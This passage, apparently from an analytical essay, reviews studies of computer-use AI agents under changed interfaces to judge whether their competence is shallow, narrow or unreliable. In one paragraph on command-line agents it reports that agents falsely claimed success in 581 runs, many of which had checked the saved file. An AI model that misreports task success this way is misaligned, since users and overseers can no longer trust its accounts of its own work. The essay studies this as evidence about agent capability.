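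Blind computer users already work under a restriction of this kind, because a screen reader announces one item at a time. In the study by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, blind and low-vision participants took an average of 211 seconds per task, compared with 92 for sighted participants. They spent part of the extra time waiting for the speech to finish so that they knew where they were. When something went wrong, they usually reselected the right item or redid the last step, whereas the agent without a mouse often replayed a long sequence of keystrokes or started again.

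A user with a narrow view of the screen therefore does not have to behave as the agents did. But these participants had used screen readers for an average of 14 years and had presumably learned to compensate. Office workers in their first hour of working from screenshots might restart tasks as often as the agent did.

### The same agents with an easier interface

Researchers can also keep the model the same and change the interface. If an agent then completes a task it used to fail, it must already have had the necessary skill, unless the new interface supplied missing knowledge or did some of the work.

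Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, ran an experiment of this kind. They consider agents in unfamiliar programs more like novices than professionals because the agents work by trial and error. But they attribute part of the agents' difficulty to interfaces designed for people. For example, an agent can easily miss a label that appears only when the pointer rests on a button, though a person would easily discover it.

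They built versions of a word processor with the same 63 functions, such as inserting a table or replacing text. The basic versions followed Nielsen's rules for usable software. The revised ones added features meant to help agents. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed within 30 steps, before and after the changes. Agent S3 used GPT-5.4 mini for planning and a smaller model for finding its targets.

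| Change to the interface | Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenCUA-7B | Agent S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer buttons, labels and states | 13 → 31 | 12 → 32 | 26 → 49 |
| Stable layout and consistent controls | 26 → 38 | 13 → 23 | 18 → 45 |
| Explicit controls for each step | 10 → 30 | 15 → 35 | 20 → 40 |
| Simple documentation and ready-made skills | 3 → 38 | 8 → 23 | 18 → 41 |
| All four | 13 → 59 | 12 → 54 | 21 → 61 |

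The fourth change tells agents how to do things, so it can't show that they already knew how. The same problem affects the last row, which contains the largest gains. The first change is a better test because it mostly made existing information easier to see. With larger buttons and permanent labels, each of the three agents completed about twice as many tasks or more.

The causes of failure also changed. A language model sorted Agent S3's failed runs by cause, and human reviewers found the same trends. Before the first change, 42% of all runs failed because the agent missed or mistook its target. Afterwards 12% did, but the share that failed because of bad reasoning rose from 25% to 37%. Some runs that had failed at the first button would evidently have failed later anyway. But the success rate rose by 23 points, so in many other runs the agent could do the rest of the task once it could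 find the buttons.

The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks that depended on the parts of the interface they had changed. The results also don't show that agents are unusual in needing such help, because no people did the tasks. Four researchers compared screenshots of the old and new versions and mostly rated them equal, but beginners, too, might do much better with larger buttons and permanent labels.

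### Changing the commands

In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) tested agents that controlled desktop programs through written commands, without using the screen. They gave the same two models the same 255 tasks on four successive releases of six programs, reasoning that developers had been improving the commands for years without thinking of AI agents. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

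Both models did better on the newest release than on the oldest in all six programs. The largest gain was in QGIS, a program for making maps, where DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 41% to 69% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 65%. But newer commands often automate more of the task. For example, one task was to colour a map by countries' economic output in bands of equal width. An agent failed in the old release, where it had to construct eleven bands one by one, but succeeded in the new release, where a single command created them all. Its success shows that it understood the request, but not that it could have built the bands itself.

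Wu and colleagues then generated new sets of commands for eight programs and tested them on 368 tasks. In the first set, each command did one small thing, so the main differences were how easily an agent could find a command and check its effect. DeepSeek's success rate rose only from 68.5% to 72.3%. Adding commands that combined several common steps raised it to 74.5%. These gains are far smaller than those in the word processor, perhaps because agents that write commands can't misclick, although the models and tasks also differed.

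Telling the agent not to use commands that read back the state of a file mattered more, lowering its success rate from 72.3% to 60.3%. But of the 581 runs in which agents wrongly reported success, 416 included an independent check of the saved result. The researchers do not say whether those agents checked the wrong detail or misjudged the right one, but a restricted view is unlikely to explain every case.

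A low score can also come almost entirely from the interface. DeepSeek completed only 17.4% of the tasks when it used a set of commands generated by another system. Almost 99% of the failures were on tasks for which the set lacked the necessary commands.

### Losing the mouse or part of the screen

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues made the interface harder to use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3% of their 60 Windows tasks when it had a mouse, a keyboard and a view of the whole screen. It completed 41.7% without the mouse, and 28.3% when it had the mouse but the screen was magnified to 150%, so that only part of it was visible. The agent had twice as many steps available under the harder conditions. The magnifier figure is uncertain, because the paper also says that the agent completed only two tasks with the magnifier.

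The agent that the researchers call a screen-reader agent worked like a sighted user without a mouse, not like a blind person. A screen reader was running, but the agent could not use the announcements and still received full screenshots. It completed 75% of tasks such as closing a frozen program, but only 17% of those that involved moving between several programs and 8% of those that involved music or video.

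These losses show that much of Claude's success depended on one way of working, but not that it misunderstood the programs. A sighted person with 20 years of experience might also struggle to edit a playlist without a mouse, although the study did not test this. All eight blind participants failed the screen recording task, which sighted people did by dragging, but nobody would infer that the blind participants had a shallow grasp of Windows. Giving Claude a list of relevant keyboard shortcuts helped only a little, so not knowing them was not its only problem.

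Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 20% to zero under both conditions. With the magnifier, it kept giving coordinates for the full screen instead of the enlarged part, so its clicks consistently landed in the wrong place. This was a single mistake, repeated with every click and unrelated to how any of the programs worked, though it would look like complete confusion to an observer.

### Two experts who would fail the sceptics' test

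People's strange errors don't always show shallow competence either. Suppose an accountant who has used Windows for twenty years switches to a Mac. She presses Ctrl+C to copy a cell, and nothing happens. She looks for the menus at the top of the window instead of the top of the screen. She closes the last window and doesn't realise that the program is still running. These errors might baffle a colleague who has only used Macs and knows that she can build a financial model.

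Her failures are strange, but her understanding of spreadsheets is as deep as it was the day before. She knows there must be a copy command and what it should do, and she will soon find it. Her competence is narrow because part of it depends on the conventions of one system.

Suppose another expert works fast and makes an uncorrected slip in 2% of her steps. If the slips are independent and each one ruins the task, she will complete a fifty-step task with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. She will sometimes fail an easy task and then complete a hard one, and the tasks she fails will vary from day to day. Her competence is unreliable, which is a serious fault in work such as accounting, but it isn't shallow either.

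A sceptic could answer that both women can show their understanding in other ways. The first can explain what she is looking for, and the second will recognise her slip when someone points it out. Agents can explain themselves too, but Mancoridis and colleagues have shown that a model's correct explanation is weak evidence that it can apply what it explains. This reply is fair, so the evidence about agents has to come mainly from what they do when a task is repeated or changed.

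The three kinds of weakness predict different results:

| Competence | The same task again | The same program with a new look | An unfamiliar system or way of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Same result | Failure | Failure |
| Narrow | Same result | Success | Failure at first |
| Unreliable | Result varies | Result varies as before | Result varies as before |

An agent can have more than one of these weaknesses. Most of the earlier results on repeated attempts are evidence of unreliability, because an agent that lacked a skill would not complete a task in one run and fail it in the next. Clearer instructions removed some of this variation. GPT-6 Astra was far more consistent, and its remaining failures need a different explanation.

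There is strong evidence that the agents' competence is narrow. The leading agents in OS-Omni did very well on Linux and much worse on macOS, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost nearly half of its successes when it could not use a mouse. A week at the Mac would improve the accountant's performance, but not that of an agent without a memory. Training may give the agent a similar improvement, as the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

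Shallowness is the hardest of the three to establish. The best evidence would be failures after a change that should not affect anyone who understood the program. When the wallpaper and icons were changed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded consistently on fewer tasks, but Kimi K2.5 was barely affected. The word processor experiment is more worrying for the small agents. They completed few of the selected tasks when labels were hidden, even though the functions were ordinary. They did much better when the labels were visible, so at least some of the difficulty was in finding the functions and not in knowing what they were for.

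The same distinctions apply to the agent that exports a PDF and stops before clicking "Save". A researcher could give it twenty export tasks in different programs and repeat each one several times. If it never confirmed an export, it would lack a rule that most office workers know. If it failed only when the button said "Done" or was in an unusual corner, its earlier successes would have depended on surface appearance, as the sceptics suspect. If it confirmed the export on some attempts but not others, with no pattern across the programs, it would have the rule but apply it unreliably.
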